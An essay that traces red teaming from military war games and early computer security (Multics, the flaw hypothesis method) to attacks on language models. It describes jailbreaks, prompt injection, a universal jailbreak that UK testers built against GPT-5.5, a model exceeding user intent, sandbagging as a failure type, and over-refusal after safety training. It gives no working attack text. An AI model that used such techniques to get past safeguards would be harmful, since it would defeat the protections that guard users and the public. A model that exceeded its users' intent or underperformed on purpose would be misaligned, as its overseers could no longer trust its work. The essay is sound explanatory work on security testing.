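# Red teaming AI systems: the human practice inherited from security and its limits at scale

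## What a red team does and how it differs from other tests

Red teaming is the practice of having people attack a system on its owner's behalf, so that the owner learns how it fails before an enemy exploits the failure or an accident exposes it. The name comes from Cold War military exercises, in which red stood for the enemy side. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI companies borrowed it from them, mainly to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In much of this work, testers type messages to a model to try to get it to produce something its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon, and they write down what worked.

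The standard security definition of a *red team*, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a group authorised to imitate a potential enemy's attacks on an organisation, in order to improve its defences by showing what a successful attack would do. Red teaming, as the term is used here, has four features. The owner has authorised the attack. The attackers take the adversary's part, so they begin with a threat model, which is a description of who the enemy is, what that enemy wants, and what they can see and change. They choose their own attacks and change them as they learn how the target responds. They report what they find so that the owner can repair it. NIST's definition leaves the free choice of attacks implicit, but it is hard to imitate an enemy using only attacks the owner has chosen.

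### The neighbouring tests

The test most similar to red teaming is the penetration test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a simulated cyberattack by authorised experts or AI systems, meant to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red teaming differs from it in degree, giving the testers more freedom. In a penetration test, the client and the tester agree beforehand on which system to attack and for how long, and the defenders usually know about the test. A red team more often gets an objective, such as obtaining the payroll records, and may reach it through the network, a forged email or an unlocked door, without warning the defenders.

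A vulnerability scan is much less like red teaming. It is software that compares a system with a catalogue of known flaws, so nobody plays an adversary and the scan cannot find flaws outside the catalogue.

Bug bounties are standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Participants choose their own attacks, and the scheme's published rules authorise them, but nobody organises them to imitate a particular enemy. Each participant chooses targets for the money or out of interest, so an owner can conclude little from a month with few reports. Bounties also tend to cover products already in use. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) therefore places them under monitoring after release and red teaming under model evaluation.

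A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, and it needs no adversary. Every system gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable. A red team gives up that comparability so that it can pursue any weakness it finds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as adversarial rather than population-representative. Because attackers look for the worst case, ten failures found in a week prove that such failures exist and show what they look like, but give almost no idea of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

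An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. An auditor may well ask for the red team's reports. But a company can follow all its procedures and still have a product with many vulnerabilities.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do at its best, such as whether it could help a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. One common design, the uplift study, compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The testers try to get the model's best performance, often with the developer's help. People confuse this kind of test with red teaming more than any other, and it is discussed below as a hard case.

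### Language models and the ways people attack them

Developers train a large language model by feeding a program an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Given a prompt (the text a user or developer puts in), the trained model produces a reply one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment from a range of likely continuations. Because each choice is partly random, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer another, so a tester can conclude very little from a single refusal.

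After its first training, a model will continue a harmful text about as readily as any other, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. Human raters disagree and make mistakes. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a security trade press article, gives this as a reason not to treat such training as strong assurance. The training gives the model a tendency to refuse, but no line of code forbids the answer.

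Many developers add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block whatever looks harmful. Layering safeguards in this way is usually called defence-in-depth, and according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. A red team has to know which layer it is attacking, because a prompt that defeats the refusal training of the model alone may fail against the product that customers use.

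An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that can use tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. It can, for example, browse the web, create files or send email. A successful attack on an agent can therefore do more harm than one on a chatbot, because it may result in a deleted database rather than bad text.

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. The attacker is normally the user. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, single templates that work, with small changes, across many forbidden requests. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. The attacker is often a third party who has planted the text in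 a web page or an email that the model will read, and the user may be the victim. Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of red-teaming results is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge, either a person or a model, counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used it. But the rate is ambiguous because it can be a share of two different things.

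Suppose a tester takes 10 forbidden requests and tries each one 20 times, making 200 attempts. Eight of the requests succeed exactly once, and the other two never succeed. The same transcripts then give a success rate of 4% per attempt (8 out of 200) and 80% per test case (8 out of 10), if a request counts as broken when any attempt on it succeeds.

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises quickly with *k* even when *p* is small. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established rival on the same model. For their own method, they sampled 392 answers to each request and scored the most promising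 one, but for the rival they took a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from the gap between 89% and 31% which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers complied.

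Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per test case matters to an attacker who can retry without penalty, while a developer who closes accounts after a few suspicious prompts has reason to look at the rate per attempt. But a rate per test case means little without the number of attempts allowed. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, but they probably are not, because a competent attacker learns from each failure.

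### What laws and institutions mean by the term

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Under this definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the testing, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this departs far from the security definition because it covers more than security and does not strictly require anyone to act as an attacker. Without an adversary, however, it is hard to see how red teaming differs from other careful testing. The definition no longer has legal force because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28*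 (2025) records.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the EU market) to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce those risks. The article does not use the term "red teaming" or specify who should attack the model and how freely. A recital to the Act, which the firm DATUREX reproduces, allows for both the provider's own staff and independent outsiders. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can use the *Code of Practice* to show that they comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, uplift studies, and "red-teaming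 and other methods of adversarial testing", so red teaming is treated here as one kind of adversarial testing, which is itself one kind of evaluation.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a clear account of how loosely people use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a system in a way that resembles a real attack. In AI, by 2023, the term had come to mean mostly typing ordinary language at a finished chatbot until it misbehaves. CSET objects that this usage leaves out AI systems that do not take text, as well as threats such as the theft of a model, the poisoning of its training data and the leaking of private data through a connected plug-in. It also emphasises safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors). Yet people also use the term for AI testing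 in general, although red teaming is only one phase of it. If a regulator requires red teaming without defining it, companies can therefore decide for themselves what testing to do, and can truthfully describe a model as red-teamed when it is neither safe nor secure.

Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), contractors at outsourcing firms described adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. Another participant's team worked from an assigned list of keywords and discussed only those, which fits poorly with the idea that red teamers choose their own attacks. The British communications regulator Ofcom likewise found no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming, what skills it requires or what it should lead to.

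### Three hard cases

Sending a model a fixed list of harmful prompts and counting the refusals is a benchmark rather than red teaming, because nobody has chosen an attack. AdvBench, the dataset that Wan and colleagues found reused most often, contains 520 such prompts. In many studies, however, the list supplies only the goals, and a person or a program looks for a wording of each one that gets past the refusal, revising it when it fails. That is red teaming by the definition above, even though the list of goals never changes. Old attacks are still useful because, as *Reality Check* (2025) notes, periodic rounds of testing can show whether an update has weakened a safeguard that used to work.

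A public contest with prizes is a less clear case of red teaming. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted one at DEF CON, the hacker convention, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET describes challenges such as getting a model to assert a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. The companies had supplied the models, so the attack was authorised, and contestants found their own ways of meeting each challenge. But they did not choose the challenges, and a contestant playing for points has different aims from a criminal or a spy. Whether such a contest counts as red teaming depends mostly on whether the organisers pass the successful attacks to the developers. A crowd may find failures that a small expert team would never think of, but the developers cannot repair them if all they receive is a leaderboard.

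Some experts, such as virologists, measure what a model knows about a dangerous field. Developers often call this red teaming, and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues is broad enough to allow it, since it includes the search for "potential for misuse". It does not qualify under the narrower definition, because the experts are trying to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards only hinder them. The *Code of Practice* asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, and a version that refuses nothing has no defences to break. The skill involved is elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's standard for it, which is that evaluators should match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, with measures such as extra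 computing power, added tools or further training. The same virologists become a red team when they try to get the same knowledge out of the version the public will use, past its refusals and classifiers.

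## How computer security developed red teaming

### War games and tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours red and blue to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that did much of its work for the US military, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with the Soviet Union as red. By the early 1960s officials were also setting up red and blue teams for questions other than combat. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, used one of each to explore which company should get a contract for an experimental aircraft.

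A war game has a red side so that someone other than the planner chooses the enemy's moves. A planner working alone tends to imagine an enemy who does what the planner expects. But the red player attacks only a plan, so the game doesn't show whether the real equipment would have worked.

When asked in 1964 how to improve reliability on a tight schedule, Walter Williams, an engineer at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, described a "tiger team". This was "a team of undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists", picked for experience, energy and imagination, who would hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem or simulation. They worked on the hardware itself but didn't imitate an enemy, because they were worried about accidental failures. A few years later, computer security specialists borrowed the name for groups that attacked working computers as an enemy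 would.

### The first attacks on shared computers

They needed such groups because of time-sharing. A time-sharing computer serves many people at once, often over telephone lines, so its operating system, the program that controls the hardware, has to keep their programs and files apart. In June 1965 the System Development Corporation (SDC), a government contractor, hosted a conference on the security of these systems. Someone there mentioned that an SDC employee had easily bypassed several safeguards on the company's own machine, and the participants asked for studies of how to break such protection.

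The Defense Department requested a task force on the problem in June 1967, and Willis Ware of RAND chaired it. Its members came from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, universities and industry. They assessed the danger on paper and ran no attacks. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), confirmed that the military had to expect deliberate attempts to penetrate shared computers. The department classified the report, although according to its preface it contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked, and RAND could not republish it openly until 1979. Ware (2000) credited the report with launching computer security in the Defense Department.

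In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the next panel's report, Anderson (1972) called the Ware report a milestone that had missed its intended effect, partly because its criteria for secure hardware and software were necessary but not sufficient. The US Air Force had hired James Anderson's consulting firm to work out how one computer could hold secrets at several classification levels while serving people who lacked clearance for some of them. Until then, security had mostly meant locked rooms, vetted staff and encrypted lines. Those measures don't stop what Anderson's panel called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system.

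The panel complained that designers had planned only for accidents. On one Honeywell system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine completely. The panel wanted a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or other programs. No program should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough to test in full.

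Anderson's panel thought Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT with industrial partners, was one of the best available starting points for such a design. It already controlled access to memory in roughly the right way. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, attacked it between March 1972 and June 1973. Schell had also managed the Anderson study. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) nevertheless reported serious flaws. One kind involved the addresses that a user's program passes to the operating system when requesting a service. The Multics machine of the time relied on software to check those addresses, and the software did not always do so properly. The next model checked them in hardware.

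Karger and Schell also planted a trap door, which is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows about it. An enemy who can plant one while programmers are still writing or distributing the software does not need to search the finished system for mistakes. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered this demonstration much more important than any individual flaw they had found. The improvements they had proposed allowed the Air Force to run Multics in a fairly benign environment, though not with the open mix of users it had hoped for.

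The Multics developers kept a list of known security flaws. In February 1974, Saltzer sent 19 colleagues, including Schell, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), which covered every security problem that someone had reported and verified but that MIT had not yet fixed. The list is an early example of tracking flaws until they are repaired, and its sixth revision suggests that people kept finding new ones.

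### The flaw hypothesis method

Early teams relied heavily on talent. Clark Weissman of SDC gave them a procedure, the flaw hypothesis method, which he published in 1973. Two years later, his colleague Richard Linde described attacks on operating systems that followed a similar approach. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, fully explains how to carry out the method.

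The method starts from the difference between attacking a system and ordinary testing, which checks that the system does what its specification promises. Weissman defined a flaw as an ability of the system that appears in no specification and that someone could exploit. Nobody can give testers a list of these flaws, so they have to guess what the flaws might be and then check their guesses.

Suppose a shared computer has a print service, and users may print only files they have permission to read.

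The team first studies the system, including its manuals, design documents, code and operators' habits. In the example, the team learns that the print service checks a user's permission when a request comes in, queues the request, and opens the file once the printer is free.

They then list the flaws they suspect, starting with a brainstorming session that includes someone who knows the system well. Weissman recommended ten places to look, beginning with flaws already found in similar systems. The interfaces between parts are another good source, because often nobody was assigned to design them. Some suspected flaws involve how people run the machine. For example, some vendors had shipped computers with the training accounts still active, which let anyone log in as the security officer. Each suspected flaw goes on its own sheet. In the example, one sheet would record that a user might ask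 to print a permitted file and then, while the request is queued, make the file's name point to a forbidden one.

Next the team ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is to exist, how much damage it would do, and how much work it would take to check. The print flaw ranks high because the long wait between the check and the reading makes it plausible, it might expose any file on the machine, and the relevant code is short. Teams usually ignore the bottom of the list. The government's evaluators similarly tried the most critical and easiest attacks first, according to *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems* from the NCSC, the National Security Agency's computer security centre.

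Most of the testing consists of reading code. The tester looks at whether the service checks permissions again when it opens the file, and if it doesn't, the flaw is real. Live tests take longer to prepare and can crash the machine, so Weissman kept them mainly for complicated flaws and flaws that depend on timing, as this one does. He also wanted them run on a separate copy of the system. There, the tester would try the switch on a dummy file and stop as soon as it worked, because the aim is to confirm the flaw and further exploitation takes time.

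The team then generalises from the flaws it has confirmed. The print service went wrong because it checked permission at one moment and relied on the answer later, so the team now suspects any other service that does the same, such as one that makes backups. This pattern is called time-of-check-to-time-of-use, and Weissman counts it among the classic flaws that testers discovered by generalising. In Linde's attack on an IBM operating system, a simple coding error came from a macro, a ready-made piece of code that programmers insert wherever they need it, so the same error appeared in many places. Testers also combine flaws, because several that look moderate may together allow a serious break-in.

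Weissman's last stage is elimination, when testers recommend repairs or, where a repair is impractical, precautions outside the system, such as stricter vetting of users. UC Davis (2025) teaches this stage as a "maybe" because testers usually leave repairs to someone else. The university was still teaching the method in 2026, when UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) covered system analysis, hypotheses, tests and generalisation, in that order.

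The work is slow. Weissman estimated that one person could get through 10 to 20 suspected flaws a month, and he thought a team should have about four people and work for no more than six months, after which people burn out. Even if it did nothing else, such a team would get through only 240 to 480 suspected flaws. Testers can find flaws much faster on a weak system. Weissman quotes a team from the 1970s that found more than 20 flaws in an IBM operating system in under ten person-hours and stopped only because it ran out of time.

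### Eligible Receiver 97

Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency (NSA) with introducing red teams to computer security in the 1980s to assess classified systems. In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, an NSA team attacked the Defense Department without warning the defenders. The team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba. It had no inside information and used only techniques and software that were freely available on the internet.

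After extensive reconnaissance, the team gained the highest level of control over more than 36 government networks. It could add and change user accounts, block services and send emails that appeared to come from legitimate officers. It also took over computers at US Pacific Command. John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense from 1997 to 1999, later recalled that "we physically got messages from the bad guys on our own computers." The scenario included attacks that caused simulated damage to power grids and to emergency telephone systems in nine cities, and it ended with the hijacking of a ship at sea. Much about the exercise is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how far the team got in every case.

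The exercise's more immediate result was a joint task force to defend the Pentagon's networks, set up in 1998 after real intrusions earlier that year had exposed the same problem. Some accounts say the exercise led directly to US Cyber Command, but this overstates the link, since the Pentagon created that command more than a decade later. The exercise was unremarkable as a search for new flaws because the team relied on public tools. It was more useful as a test of the organisation because it put commanders in a position where they could not trust their own messages, which laboratory work on one operating system cannot do.

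### The professional routine

The red teaming that companies and governments now commission follows a fairly settled routine, which starts with the threat model. Weissman called this the posture of the attacker, and asked whether the team would play an insider or an outside hacker and whether it could run its own code on the system. For systems meant to hold secrets at several classification levels, he told testers to assume the worst case, an authorised user who exceeds his authority.

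The client and the team also agree on rules of engagement, which list the systems that are off limits, the methods the team may use, and the people to call if something goes wrong. Team members who enter buildings often carry a letter of authorisation with the phone numbers of several people who can vouch for them at night. The rules must also set when the work ends. Weissman argued that penetration testing should not be an acceptance test for vendors, because a search for flaws has no natural end and no sensible vendor could bid on it. He listed several possible stopping points, such as a fixed number of flaws or amount of time, but observed that most tests stop when the money and resources run out.

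Some teams imitate a particular adversary, often using ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. If a bank worries mostly about one criminal group, its red team can use only that group's known methods and see which ones the defenders notice. The exercise is realistic, but the bank learns little from it about an attacker who does something new.

Specialists disagree about whether a red team should have a specific target to capture. Weissman thought this a waste and gave an example from the early 1980s. A highly sensitive agency gave a team one week to reach a dummy file on a system that it considered well protected. The testers had effective control of the operating system within an hour, but their hastily written patch was off by a few bytes and set a printer running without end. They fixed the patch while the agency's observer watched, and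 the agency called off the exercise. The agency had learned that it was vulnerable, but the team had spent the hour debugging a break-in instead of listing flaws. Many later red teams accept the lost time because they want to test the defenders as well as the software, and only an intruder with a goal can test defenders.

UC Davis teaches that a penetration study is useful more for its documentation and conclusions, such as whether flaws are endemic, than for a successful break-in. After the owner repairs what it can, testers try the system again. Weissman wanted this retest to repeat the whole procedure, since repairs can introduce new flaws. Majumdar and colleagues make the same demand of AI developers, and warn that red teaming becomes performative when nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes.

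### What attacking and patching cannot do

By 1972 Anderson's panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break into its target, but it still called the value of these teams questionable. Their results depended heavily on who was in them, and if a team did fail to break in, Anderson wrote, all anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown.

The reasoning applies to any search without a complete list of places to look. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one doesn't show whether the system has no flaws or the team was too small, too tired or looking in the wrong place. Most tests end when the budget runs out, so a team's report that it found nothing more partly reflects how much testing the budget allowed.

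I take it that nobody disputes the logic, but there is room for disagreement about how little a failure tells us.

Weissman agreed that penetration testing cannot prove that a system has no flaws, but he thought it could put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. That is fair if the team is strong. If a team would catch a serious flaw four times out of five, its failure to find one is good evidence that there isn't one. But nobody knows this rate for a real team, and it changes whenever the team's members change.

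Anderson's panel was even harsher about repairing flaws as teams found them, a practice that critics call penetrate-and-patch. It considered patching "futile" for a system that had to keep secrets of different levels separate, and it estimated what each alternative would cost the owner and a malicious user.

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
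| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–$250,000 |
| Redesigns and rebuilds everything | $10 million | Attack blocked |

On these figures, an owner who patches spends half a million dollars to make an attack $5,000 more expensive. The panel also cited a real case in which the user and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it after a successful attack. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, but a second team broke in again with less than one person-week of work.

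The bottom row deserves more suspicion than the others because nobody had yet built such a system, so "blocked" was only a hope, and the panel was asking the Air Force to pay for the research. But the argument against patching does not depend on that row. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the owner has to fix them all, and if the design is unsound, new flaws will keep appearing. Irvine, in *Security*, also concluded that developers have to build in resistance to penetration from the start.

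Weissman answered that most human progress comes in small steps and that products do improve from one version to the next. He also denied that his method was penetrate-and-patch. The generalising step supports that denial, because correcting a faulty macro removes every copy of the error. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues describe how a student team broke into a major time-sharing system, and they recommend such tests as cost-effective until better designs arrive. The Defense Department's criteria for secure systems, published in the 1980s, required systems in the higher classes to come with evidence of a sound design and then survive penetration testing. Systems in the lower classes were exempt because attackers were always likely to succeed against them.

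Most of the software industry kept patching flaws anyway. In 2002, Karger and Schell judged that Multics, which they had broken into 30 years earlier, was still more secure than the systems then in use.

### What security automated, and what it left to people

Much of this work is repetitive, and security specialists automated the repetitive parts long before AI red teaming began. The early vulnerability scanners that Polk (1992) reviewed in a guide for NIST checked for weak passwords, unsafe settings, missing bug fixes and altered files. Scanners can run these checks every night on a thousand machines, which a person can't do, but they find only the flaws in their catalogue.

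Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large amounts of random or malformed input and watching for crashes. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin named the technique, and in 1990 they reported that random characters had crashed or hung at least a quarter of the standard utilities on the Unix systems they tried. Fuzzing works because developers have usually fixed the errors in the well-used parts of a program, while strange input reaches the parts that hardly anyone uses. A person then has to work out why the program crashed and whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

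Weissman had put implementation errors last among his ten places to look. He explained that many of them are typing mistakes, which occur in no logical pattern, so a person cannot find them by reasoning. A fuzzer can make millions of attempts with little effort and does not depend on reasoning, so it does best on the kind of flaw that Weissman's testers had least hope of finding. Crashes are also easy to detect, so nobody needs to read the output of every attempt.

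Later tools automated more of the attack. Metasploit stores known exploits and lets a tester launch them with a few commands, and some companies now run automated attacks continuously instead of commissioning a yearly test. People still decide which enemy to imitate, notice that two parts of a design rest on different assumptions, combine minor flaws, talk their way past a receptionist and explain to the owner what matters most. RAND's early analysts thought that "a penetrator seems to develop a diabolical frame of mind", which they found hard to emulate. Irvine and Levin use the flaw hypothesis method in their own course, and their *Teaching Security Engineering Principles* describes building secure systems as an art that students learn through apprenticeship and practice. That makes skilled people slow to train, and in Weissman's experience they also wear out after about six months on the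 job.

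## What changes when the target is a language model

Security red teams mostly attack software that people wrote to follow definite rules. When they find a way in, they can usually say which rule it breaks, repeat the attack, point to the faulty code and check that the fix works. All of this is harder with a language model, and some failures that developers worry about involve no attacker.

### Knowing what counts as a flaw

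Security testers never had a complete list of flaws, but when they found a flaw, they could usually name the rule it broke. If a file is restricted to its owner and a stranger reads it, the protection has failed, whatever the file contains.

Developers write most of their rules for a language model in ordinary language, and applying them takes judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of a family of models, mentions a ban on "graphic or gratuitously gory content". A tester who gets a bloody battle scene from the model has to decide whether the gore was gratuitous, which may depend on what the user was writing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the criterion for failure "behavioral and contextual", and its examples of failure range from leaking information to deliberately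 underperforming.

People agree that some model outputs are harmful and disagree about others. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sorted 104 research papers by this distinction. Only 19 dealt purely with output that is unacceptable in any setting, such as leaked private data. Another 69 dealt purely with output that people disagree about, such as hate speech or instructions for building a bomb. Asking how to build a bomb is a standard test query, although Wikipedia covers related material. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort on the disputed kind.

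### What an attacker can type

Every word of a prompt can affect a language model's answer. A website's search box also accepts any text, but the software behind it handles nearly all text the same way, by looking up the words and returning the matches, so a tester can concentrate on the few characters that have a special meaning to the database. A twenty-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^80 possible sequences, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, no team could try more than a tiny fraction of the rest. In *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, Shoemaker (2025) tells literary scholars that language is these models' largest attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can put something into a system. Some of the attacks in Feffer and colleagues' survey use ciphers or less widely spoken languages, which models handle less well.

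Testers also lose one of their best methods, reading the code, because nobody can read a model's weights that way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the properties that distinguish AI from ordinary software, though it notes that programs with unpublished code are opaque too. A red team therefore has to check nearly every suspicion on the running model. The team also has trouble generalising from a successful attack, as the flaw hypothesis method requires, because it often can't tell why the attack worked.

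### Repeating an attack

A model's replies are partly random, so an attack that worked once may fail on the next try, and reproducing it means estimating how often it works. OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of certain kinds of abuse and safety risk, accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. The threshold spares the company many unrepeatable reports, but it is a lenient standard for the product. An injection that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who planted it where a thousand agents would read it could expect about 100 victims.

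Randomness also makes it harder to confirm a repair. Suppose a developer reruns an old attack 100 times after an update and it never succeeds. If the tries are independent, an attack that still works 3% of the time would fail all 100 tries about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 tries, and those tests cover only one wording of one attack.

Ordinary software also has intermittent flaws. The print queue flaw described earlier depends on timing, so an attempt to exploit it may fail several times before it works. But a tester who has read the code knows the flaw is there even when the attempt fails.

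### Repairing a flaw

Programmers can remove many security flaws by changing a few lines of code, but a model's tendency to answer a forbidden request depends on a vast number of weights, and nobody knows which to edit. More safety training may help, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Bug bounties depend on flaws that someone can fix. By 2024, OpenAI's terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd excluded model safety issues because such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The 2026 programme accepts some of them but still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns. For flaws outside the programme's listed categories, OpenAI asks for "discrete remediation steps".

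Sinha and colleagues point out that computer security has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers deal with both by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding layers of defence. Language models differ from other software in that such flaws are normal rather than exceptional.

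### Harm without an intruder

A language model can harm people without anyone attacking it. A chatbot can give someone the wrong dose for a medicine, a biased model can rank an applicant too low, and an agent can delete the wrong files. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended on coding tasks, although it rarely did so. Traditional red teams look mainly for harm to the organisation that owns the system, but the people harmed by a language model are often its users or the public.

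Developers need to know how often failures of this sort happen, and searching for the worst case doesn't measure that. To estimate the frequency, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the largest GPT-5.6 model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, though the labels may be imprecise for such rare events. Red teamers can still find kinds of failure that nobody thought to count, for example by playing a confused or desperate user, though they are then no longer imitating an attacker.

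### A database flaw and a jailbreak

Two cases from 2026 show how much these differences matter. In February a researcher at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to look for flaws in Ghost, an open-source program for publishing websites. Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, describes an SQL injection flaw, named after SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. Ghost let visitors filter a list and pasted their filter text straight into a database command, so a visitor could write text that the database would carry out.

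The researcher reproduced the flaw with two web requests that differed only in whether a condition in their text was true. One returned a normal list and the other returned an error, which showed that the database was executing the visitor's text. A longer demonstration extracted a key that gave full control of the site.

Ghost's developers received the report on 15 February and released a patch the next day. The new code sends the database a command with blanks and, separately, the visitor's text as values to fill them, so the database never treats the text as a command. The developers also added automated tests to check that the text is sent separately and that the filter still works. Anyone can repeat the two original requests on the patched version to see whether they still behave differently.

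Even this repair had limits. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22596* (2026) records a SQL injection flaw in another part of Ghost, published a month earlier, so fixing one such flaw had not removed them all. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reported that attackers had used the February flaw against more than 700 domains, presumably because many site owners had not installed the patch. But sites that had installed it were safe from this flaw.

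Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, they developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

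OpenAI had no single command to rewrite, so it updated its safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it. The public accounts describe the attack in some detail but do not show whether the repair worked.

Even a completed retest would have been less conclusive than Ghost's. If the testers had rerun their jailbreak and failed, they would have learned only that the new safeguards blocked that wording. David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. To learn more, the testers would have had to spend further hours attacking the updated system from scratch, and somebody would have had to send it ordinary requests from security professionals to see how many it now refused. If the second attack had taken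 60 hours instead of six, OpenAI would have known that an attack now took more effort, which is roughly what Anderson's panel tried to estimate for patched operating systems.

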